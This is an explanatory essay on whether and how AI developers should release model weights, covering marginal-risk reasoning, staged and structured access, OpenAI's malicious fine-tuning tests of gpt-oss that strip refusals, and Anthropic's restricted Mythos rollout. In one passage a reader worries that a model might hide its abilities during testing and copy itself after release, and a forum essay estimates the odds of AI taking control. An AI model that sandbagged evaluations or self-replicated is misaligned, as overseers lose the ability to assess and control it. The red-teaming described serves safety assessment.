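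Filtering is therefore most useful when the missing data is scarce and its holders can keep it scarce. The hazard is then a particular dataset, which its holders can identify and control in the usual way, by restricting access. A developer who publishes a filtered model relies on them to do so for as long as copies of the model exist.

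## Judging whether a release does more harm than good

After filtering, the developer still has to decide whether to publish what remains. Scientists with a risky finding ask whether people who would misuse it could get it anyway, whether those people could use it, whether it would help defenders more than attackers, and whether a delay would do any good. A developer releasing weights also has to ask what happens if the decision is wrong, because nobody can take back the weights once they are published.

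### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication does little harm if the people who would misuse a finding already have it or will soon get it another way. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". Attackers may discover the knowledge themselves, get it from one another, or read it when somebody else publishes it.

Few attackers could produce a capable model themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. A government could afford that, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by its most capable misusers, since many others have less money and skill. However, none of them would need to train a model if someone stole the weights and shared them.

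The harm from a release also depends on whether attackers can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much an attacker must add to a publication to cause harm. For hacking, a capable model and a free agent program now provide most of what an attacker needs. They provide much less for a biological attack, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests.

The same publication may also help defenders. How much it helps depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people will now work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how easily it can be distributed. For software flaws, all these factors favor defenders. A company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system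 with one that had no master key. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the locks, because it exploits social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Engineers cannot patch people's habit of recognizing one another by voice. Software that detects AI output provides limited help, because an attacker can run the same detector and keep only the output it misses.

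A general-purpose model has many uses, and the balance between attack and defense differs among them. In computer security, defenders can run the model on their own programs and fix the flaws it finds. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to favor defenders, who have better access to their own systems, provided they invest in the tools and keep up with attackers. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. A vaccine against a new virus, even a fast one, takes far longer to produce than a software patch. A developer who publishes the weights for security work also makes them available for work on viruses.

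### Adding up the harm

A simple formula combines these considerations:

added harm = Σ (N × Δp × D) − B

The sum runs over groups of potential misusers. N is the number of members in a group, Δp is how much the release changes each member's chance of successful misuse, and D is the damage one successful misuser does. B is the harm better defense prevents.

The following numbers are invented. They cover one year of misuse of a new hacking ability, which the developer could release as a paper or as weights.

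| Group | Number | Damage by each who succeeds | Change in chance: paper | Added harm: paper | Change in chance: weights | Added harm: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100,000 | $20,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 point | $20 million |
| Skilled criminals with little money | 2,000 | $1 million | 0.1 points | $2 million | 10 points | $200 million |
| Well-funded criminal gangs | 20 | $50 million | 10 points | $100 million | 15 points | $150 million |
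| Hostile states | 5 | $1 billion | 1 point | $50 million | 1 point | $50 million |
| Total | | | | $152 million | | $420 million |
| Harm that better defense prevents | | | | $60 million | | $250 million |
| Net added harm | | | | $92 million | | $170 million |

The well-funded gangs account for about two thirds of the harm from publishing the paper, because they can afford to build the system it describes. If the weights are released, skilled criminals cause the most harm, because they can use the trained model but could never have paid to train one from the paper.

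Novices add little harm here only because each does so little damage. If agents let a successful novice do as much damage as a skilled criminal, the harm from novices would rise from $20 million to $1 billion. If defenders instead used the weights well enough to prevent $450 million of harm, the original release would reduce net harm by $30 million. Whether a release does more harm than good can therefore depend on how much damage each successful novice does and how much harm defenders prevent, and nobody knows either number well.

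Rare disasters can outweigh everything in the table. Suppose 100 people would like to start a pandemic, a release raises each one's annual chance of success by one in 100,000, and a pandemic does $10 trillion of damage. The added expected harm is $10 billion a year, even though in any given year there will most likely be no pandemic.

The formula also treats the groups as separate, but a skilled criminal can sell a finished tool to novices. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, it covers only security and leaves out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, which might justify a release that makes misuse somewhat worse.

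### Marginal risk

Δp depends on what people could do before the release. Kapoor and colleagues' method measures an open model's marginal risk relative to closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

The method Kapoor and colleagues propose has six steps. An analyst identifies a threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defenses, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. The researchers checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six had not shown how much open models added to the dangers they described, though the dangers may still be real.

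They also tried the method on two threats and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools for this and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with an open model. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed long before open image models, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, non-experts can then use it, and many such models run on a phone.

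The evidence behind the first result is now out of date, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre links cheaper attacks partly to open models. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to repeat the method as models improved, so this is not an objection to it. But a finding of low marginal risk soon becomes outdated, while the weights stay available indefinitely. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not cover unforeseen dangers or weigh risks against benefits.

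### What other developers will do

Developers often argue that a competitor will soon publish an equally good model, so holding back their own would achieve nothing. A marginal risk analysis can support this argument. Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should disregard the argument and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose five laboratories have equally dangerous models, and each expects one of the others to publish. All five publish, and each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference. If they had all followed Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, none would have published.

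The rule's weakness is that no laboratory can make the others follow it. If four out of five laboratories publish anyway, the one that holds back gives up the benefits of openness and prevents almost no harm. The rule therefore makes most sense where developers watch one another and one company's restraint encourages restraint elsewhere. Those conditions were more plausible in the small research community of 2020 than they are among today's competing companies in the United States, China and Europe.

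Total risk can climb even when each developer measures marginal risk correctly. If each new open model raises the chance of success for the table's 2,000 skilled criminals by two percentage points over the best model already available, each release adds $40 million of expected damage a year. Developers who set a limit of $50 million per release would each approve theirs. After ten releases, the added expected damage is $400 million a year.

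The result depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against 2023, the tenth release in the example would show the whole $400 million. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase.

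*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remained stricter than the competitor's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

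Releasing a second dangerous model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals already know about the first model, can easily use it instead, and gain nothing from using the two together. A famous company's release could raise the risk by bringing the ability to people who had never heard of the first model. Accidents are also likely to increase, because more people use risky models.

Williams and colleagues also compare the situation to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A scenario on the forum page *marginal risk is bs* has a similar structure. Three developers race to build a superintelligent AI, with an 89.28% chance of disaster. With only two developers the chance would be 86.4%, so the third seems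 responsible for less than three percentage points of the risk.

Developers still need to consider marginal risk. If they looked only at total risk, they might refuse to publish a model weaker than one anybody can already download. Total risk is also hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare. A sensible compromise is to use marginal risk to compare releases, but also to measure how much total risk has increased since a fixed date and limit that increase. Somebody would have to enforce the limit across companies, which nobody currently does.

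### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to use delay as a precaution. OpenAI had trained the language model in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. It worried about mass-produced fake text, so it published only the smallest in February, then released the others in steps, ending with the largest in November.

OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe say critics used the same comparison against it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team published one, he accepted that they were, but argued that researchers therefore needed access to them to prepare defenses. The Brown University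 students who rebuilt GPT-2 wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same and that partial publication was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, noted that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw publicly.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a month makes sense for software because it is long enough to write a patch. No patch would make readers immune to convincing fake text, and teaching them to distrust what they read might also make them distrust the truth. This is a good argument against copying the rules of computer security, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's longer delay was useful. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to build detectors or study how people respond to fake text.

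The outcome does little to settle whether the delay was justified. GPT-2 was not used to flood the internet with propaganda in 2019, but that may be because it wrote poorly by later standards. The students published their version before OpenAI had released its largest model, so the delay kept the model's abilities from skilled people for only about six months.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

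By 2025, developers knew that users could remove a model's refusals, so testing only the published version would reveal little about misuse. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that August, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

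They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it separately in two dangerous subjects. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist material, including laboratory instructions with mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. For computer security, they gave it 264 hacking exercises and a computer to practice on.

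According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one of the two questions behind the release decision was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored slightly above the company's closed model o3 on one and below it on the others. Neither model could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

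Wallace and colleagues also assessed marginal risk, meaning whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The altered version was generally the strongest open model, but they had not given the others the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead. They judged the marginal risk small, and OpenAI published the weights.

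The tests may still have missed something. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was limited and their agent software simple. They also did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. An attacker with better tools, or one working a year later, might get more out of the same weights.

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR counted eight, including five of its six most urgent. In the remaining urgent one, METR asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but would not say what they were. Outsiders could therefore check how the researchers tested the model, but not how close it came to failing.

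OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. The review also left out cases such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. An attacker who started from that model would need much less than a million dollars.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, relied on its own rules and had no external oversight. METR's involvement only partly answers the last objection, because METR reviewed the method but had no say in the decision. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Despite its gaps, OpenAI's study gave the public more to examine than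 either company did.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could raise the absolute risk to a high level even if no single release raised it much. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking results a year later supported their concern about the pace.

### Why permanence makes waiting valuable

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't close an open one. They conclude that developers should set a lower threshold of dangerous ability for open models than for closed ones. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, helped develop the framework.

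To see why permanence matters, suppose a model would bring $300 million of benefits but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden ability that would cause $2 billion of harm. The expected value of publishing the weights now is $300 million − 0.1 × $2 billion, or $100 million, which seems to favor release.

Now suppose six months of testing would reveal the ability if it exists, but the delay would reduce the benefits by $50 million, to $250 million. The developer would then publish only if the model is safe, so the expected value would be 0.9 × $250 million, or $225 million. Waiting is better, even though publishing at once would also be worthwhile.

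If the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, a dangerous model would do, say, only $100 million of net harm before the developer switched it off. Launching at once would then be worth 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 100, or $260 million, which is better than waiting. With the same risks, the developer should therefore launch the model immediately as a closed service but wait six months before offering it as a download.

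Real tests might miss the danger, but in this example waiting is still better as long as they would catch it at least 29% of the time. Waiting loses its value if the developer learns nothing from the tests, or if a competitor publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

The dangers of a released file also change over time, even if nobody modifies it. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the path to harm into stages. Malicious people first have to notice that an ability could help them, then turn it into something they can use, and then find it worthwhile enough to continue. They call this progression an access ratchet because people generally can't undo an increase in access.

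An ability that nobody has yet misused could be at any point on this path. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video. Nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product in the three years it had existed, and this made harmful use far less likely. The lack of misuse was therefore weak evidence that the technique was harmless. When a model's weights are released, much of the second stage is complete that day, and better agent programs can later shorten the rest.

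Delaying a release can slow the irreversible spread of capabilities, and Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that this may give society time to strengthen its defenses. Delay helps most when defenders have a specific task to finish, such as replacing vulnerable cryptography, and less when nobody knows what to prepare for.

### The case for open weights

Delaying a release has drawbacks too, because open weights bring benefits that a closed service can't easily match. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, look for biases and flaws that the company missed or chose not to disclose, and study the model's internal workings, which a chat window doesn't reveal. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. Safety filters also block some legitimate research, such as simulating unpleasant behavior online.

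Releasing a model also helps defenders. A hospital or a power company can run an open model on its own machines to look for weaknesses, without sending confidential details to another company. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can rehearse attacks with the same tools that criminals would use. Open models also work without a reliable internet connection, and users can adapt them to languages that the large companies neglect.

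The argument about power is the hardest to express in dollars. If a few companies control all the capable models, they decide what billions of people may ask and what answers they get. Open weights let others make different choices. They also reduce dependence on a single supplier, a benefit that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alongside easier safety research. Anthropic's customers were cut off in June 2026, but no official could do that to a hospital running a downloaded model.

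These benefits have limits. Without the training data, outsiders still can't trace many biases to their source. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the chip market, but they expect failures to become less uniform because people adapt open models in different ways. Tse and colleagues warn instead that if many applications are built on a few open models, the applications will share the same flaws, and nobody can make all their operators install a correction. Both effects seem real, and which is larger probably depends on how much users change the models they download.

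*Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run, but acknowledges that few studies measure the economic value of open-weight models specifically. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act as the models' abilities grew.

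### Estimates of severe harm

The forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that openly releasing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had this ability. Almost all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million people.

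The essay puts the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Multiplying 0.1% by 30 million gives 30,000 deaths a year, so an average of 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.33% or a deadlier disease. The essay calls the estimate very uncertain, largely because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people would attempt an attack.

One reader objects that terrorists already have many ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. This is a fair reason to doubt high estimates, but the essay's argument depends on only a few serious attempts over many years. Widely publicized early attacks might also inspire imitators, as mass shootings seem to.

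At $1 million to $10 million per death, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To outweigh that cost through economic benefits alone, open release would have to raise the world's income by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release of the same models. According to the essay, it probably would not raise income by that much.

Even so, the essay concludes that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. It estimates about a 30% chance that AI systems eventually take control from humanity, and argues that open weights reduce this danger by helping independent safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. It does not recommend such releases, however, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. Its conclusion also changes for more capable models, such as those that make AI research progress 1.5 times as fast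 or that can spread and maintain themselves without human help.

Much therefore depends on how useful the largest open models are to safety researchers. Another reader replies that these researchers have barely used them and mostly work with models small enough to run cheaply. If so, developers could hold back the most dangerous models and still keep most of the research benefit by publishing small ones. The essay answers that researchers will probably use bigger models as their tools improve.

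Others think the essay underestimates the danger. One reader worries that a model might hide its abilities during testing and begin copying itself after release. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk more than closed release does. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that most defenses proposed by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei assume that bad actors don't have the weights.

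The case for accepting so many expected deaths also depends on how little access AI companies give outside researchers. By the essay's own account, the benefits of publishing the weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

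## Giving access to a model without giving out its files

A company can give safety researchers better access to a closed model without publishing it. A model is a tool as well as information, so its developer can let people use it without giving them the files. Shevlane calls this structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. It requires the developer to limit what people do with the model and to stop them from making a copy that lacks those limits.

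### Controls on use and controls on copying

Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Some are part of the software and others are procedures around it. Suppose a developer doesn't want anyone to use a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could leave medical text out of the training data, but that would also make the model worse at translating hospital leaflets. Alternatively, the developer could ask applicants what they plan to do and turn away those who want to diagnose patients, which would leave the model just as good at translation.

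OpenAI's service for GPT-3, a language model it introduced in 2020, was an early example. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive cases, including tools for writing social media posts, individually. OpenAI could enforce these rules because every request passed through its computers, where it could watch for violations and block the people responsible.

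A second set of controls, on modification and reproduction, protects the controls on use. Users could remove the use controls by retraining the model, so the developer has to keep the weights, training code and data from them and guard these files against theft. The developer also has to limit how many answers each customer can collect, because a competitor could use the answers to train its own model, a method called distillation.

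In principle, a developer could build such controls into a file that people download. Shevlane describes one proposal to add extra weights that leave the model's answers unchanged but ruin its performance if anyone alters them. Another is to train a model that works well only with a secret key. If the key expires, the developer could withdraw the model. But the developer can't see what happens on somebody else's computer, and a determined user can attack the protection for as long as they like. Shevlane considers this approach hard to make work and worth attempting mainly where hosting won't work, as in a self-driving car that may lose its internet connection.

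Both kinds of control are much easier to apply to a hosted model, because the user never has a file to alter. If customers discover a dangerous ability, the developer can also block the requests that call for it, change the model or switch it off.

A hosted model can still be modified and studied. A developer can fine-tune the model on a customer's data after checking what the customer wants to change. A researcher could write a program to analyze the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and send back the results. Shevlane leaves open how much detail is safe to reveal. For example, the model's probabilities for every possible token would help a researcher study how certain the model is, but they would also help someone distill it.

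### The Paraphrase Project

Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft faced a similar choice in the autumn of 2023, when they discovered that AI tools for designing proteins could produce variants of dangerous proteins that DNA companies' screening software failed to recognize. They told a few companies, officials and specialists, who worked on a remedy in confidence. The wider industry heard about the problem in the summer of 2024, once updated software was available. *Science* published the finding in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) more than a year later.

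In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that the first software fix took a week or two and the first draft of the paper took a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to publish.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom to tell at the start. They thought anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours was worth including, because that person was already close to the problem. Jacob Beal, one of the scientists, remarked that there is no point in putting up a door behind someone who is already in the room. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted full publication, so that other people could repeat the work and build better defenses. Others thought the details too dangerous to share at all. The journal's reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had left out.

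For each piece of material, the team asked what harm someone could do with it and whether publishing it would add to the risk. This assessment of marginal risk led them to publish much that an earlier version, posted in December 2024, had left out. The final paper reports the weakness, the general approach, and how well the screening tools performed before and after the update.

The team withheld the sequences they had generated, the record of which ones the screening software caught, and the code. A capable person could assemble something similar from public tools, but having it ready-made would save them work. The code was the most sensitive of the three, for much the same reason that Ovadya and Whittlestone separate usable software from other hazards.

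Scientists who want this material apply to IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whom to approve, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

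Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says the designers thought about what should get an applicant rejected rather than accepted. Most people with a recognizable institution (or a good explanation for not having one) and a reason for wanting the data should succeed. IBBIS gives rejected applicants a list of reasons and invites them to reply.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can make material public if the risk subsides, and another trusted organization will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work in perpetuity. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues again withheld their supplementary data and directed requests to IBBIS in a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026).

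This meets demands for reproducibility better than secrecy does, but it is not structured access in Shevlane's sense, because approved scientists receive the files. IBBIS can hold them to their agreement but can't retrieve a leaked copy. That risk seems tolerable here because few people need the material and the updated screening software should make a leak less useful to an attacker. A leak of a powerful model's weights would be much worse, since no single update could protect against everything the model might do.

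### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has proposed rules for the models themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) bases access on how dangerous a tool is and how much of it the user receives.

| Risk level | Example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
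|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades immunity | Such users, if they have a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
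| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on what their variants do | Such users, if they have a specific project that requires it | Such users, if they have a reason to need it |

Hosting a model relaxes the requirements by one step at every level above the lowest. The checks become stricter with each level. An institutional email address may be enough to show that someone is a legitimate user. To establish a reason for access, the host might hold a video call and look at the applicant's publications. To verify a specific project, the host might ask for grant documents or telephone a colleague.

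A model as broad as Evo 2 would probably be at level 2 or above, so under these rules its developers could not have posted the weights for anyone to download.

For levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello recommend a licence that forbids recipients to pass the model on. A licence alone is weak protection. If 500 people receive the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. These numbers are invented, but the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights suggests that the worry is realistic. Carter and Butchello also mention the stronger option of letting approved users work with the weights on a protected computer that prevents downloading.

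They argue that hosting can widen access as well as restrict it, because a biologist can use a simple web page without a powerful computer or any programming skill. Google DeepMind hosts a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, that anyone can use online. People with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can also obtain the weights.

The risk levels are still rough, and few developers have the expertise to assess their own models. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, wrote in early 2026 that NTI would next define the levels more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate how managed access works.

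### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied structured access to a general-purpose model on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction.

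About 50 organizations received access through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among them and says the program is meant to give defenders a head start. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

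In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it knew of no developer, itself included, that had built them yet. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Selected partners could use the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

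Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly. This may be because sending every question on a subject to a weaker model is easier than telling a defender's question from an attacker's, which Anthropic had called a major challenge. Or the company may have settled for less than it had said it needed. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports Anthropic's warning that the precautions were not perfect, and within days the US government and the company were arguing over a jailbreak.

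Hosting let Anthropic sell one model as two products. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November, are the same model. On a test of scientific research, where Fable's safeguards interfered with some tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The average user therefore lost very little on that test, although a virologist might find that the safeguards block most of her work. She can apply for fuller access through a verification program. Security teams have a similar program, which has offered three levels of access since October, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

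An open-weight release could not separate the two groups in this way. Anyone who downloaded Fable's weights would also have Mythos, because they could run the model without the software that diverts their questions.

Project Glasswing gave defenders only temporary protection. By the autumn, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in most hacking tests, so the defenders' head start lasted roughly half a year. Anthropic says that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them, so defenders may have spent part of that time building up a backlog of unrepaired flaws.

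### Reproducibility and the cost to researchers

Scientists object that they can't properly check results from a model they can't examine. Carter and Butchello report that most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make data and tools openly available. They suggest that hosts accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, including access to the weights where necessary.

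This would satisfy a journal's reviewer, but it is less useful to an outsider who suspects a problem with a model and needs the developer's permission to investigate. The developer has an obvious interest in refusing critics or approving them slowly.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) raises the more practical objection that many laboratories would do more work for less recognition. Its author serves on committees that decide promotions at the University of Virginia. It took years to persuade such committees to give credit for open-source software, and most of them still wouldn't see a managed release as a comparable contribution. A laboratory that hosts its model also has to pay for computers and maintenance long after the grant has ended.

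Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms. That would solve much of the cost problem. The promotion problem would remain until the committees changed their minds, though acceptance of the IBBIS arrangement by a journal such as *Science* may help.

### Power, fairness and dependence on the host

A host decides what other people may do with a model, and a company that earns money from access may decide badly. Shevlane replies that open release doesn't transfer this power to the public, because it frees each user to use the model without giving anyone a say in how others use it. A community that wanted to forbid landlords to screen tenants with a model would find the rule harder to enforce once every landlord had the file.

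Shevlane also doubts that wide availability favors the weak. Handcuffs help the police more than anyone else, because the police have the legal authority to make arrests. Likewise, an employee can't simply start using an AI surveillance system on the boss.

Shevlane is right that open weights don't provide collective control, but the freedom they provide is still valuable. A dissident whom every host has refused needs a model she can run herself, whether or not she has a vote on the rules. Shevlane's reply also depends on how good the rules that bind the host are. Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies set standards for access and require companies to let outside researchers test their models.

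Checks on users can be unfair even when the host means well. Interviewees told Carter and Butchello that tests of legitimacy tend to favor people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. An automated check might reject a scientist at a young institute in Malawi because she has a free email account and few publications. One interviewee wanted a person rather than a program to judge the evidence. That would be fairer, but slower and more expensive.

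Hosting protects a model only while its files stay secret. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the host's controls, and if the thief publishes them, anyone can download them, just as if the company had released them itself. A company can improve its security, but more capable models are also more attractive targets. Even so, hosting a model is safer than releasing its weights, because hosted weights may never be stolen.

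Customers also depend on the host to stay in business, keep prices reasonable and continue offering the model. A government can interrupt the service, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Customers give up some privacy as well. By default, Anthropic keeps data from use of its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, though it is developing a system that would store the data on the customer's own computers instead.

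### Outside bodies that decide on access

Several of these objections are weaker if the developer doesn't decide who gets access. Shevlane suggests a "GitHub for structured access", after the website where programmers share code. This central organization would host many developers' models and employ experts to apply the same standards to all of them. Small laboratories could use it instead of building their own systems, and an applicant whom one developer dislikes would be more likely to be judged fairly.

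IBBIS already does something like this for sensitive data and code, although it doesn't host a powerful general-purpose model. Carter and Butchello note that CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools. One participant in their project suggested that journals could set up platforms for the tools they publish.

Users would have to trust the organization. A platform run by a US national laboratory might have the best computers and security, but some foreign scientists could find it difficult to take part. One interviewee said that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

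A hub that stored the weights of many leading models would also attract thieves, and companies would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable files. It might be more realistic for each company to keep hosting its own model while an independent committee rules on applications for access. The company would still control the machines and could delay access, but it would have to do so publicly.

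No such committee yet makes the final decision about who can use the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and for a few weeks in June the Commerce Department decided who could use Mythos 5.

The table compares the main ways to release a model or the research behind it. The last column shows what is lost compared with a full release of weights, code and training data.

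| Form of release | What the user gets | Whether the developer can withdraw it | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and training data for everyone | The whole model, to run, study, alter and share | No | Nothing |
| Weights for everyone | A model to run, study, alter and share | No | The means to trace its behavior to the training data |
| Weights for approved users | The same, under a licence that may forbid sharing | Only on paper, since copies remain | Access for anyone who fails the checks, and often the right to share altered versions |
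| A protected file that needs a key | A model to run on one's own computer, within limits | Partly, if the key expires and the protection holds | Most fine-tuning and study of the internal workings |
| A hosted model for everyone, with safeguards | Answers, and sometimes supervised fine-tuning | Yes | The internal workings, work on blocked subjects, and repeat experiments once the host retires the model |
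| A hosted model for vetted users | Answers with fewer safeguards | Yes, for one user or for all | The internal workings, privacy from the host, and access for those who fail the checks |
| A hosted model that runs researchers' own tests | The results of an approved analysis | Yes, though not results already sent | The freedom to explore without asking, and any detail the host considers too revealing |
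| A paper, with sensitive data and code for approved users | The main findings, and files for repeating the work | Not once someone has the files | Time spent applying, and the right to share the files |
| A paper alone | A description of the method and results | No | The model itself, unless they can afford to build another |
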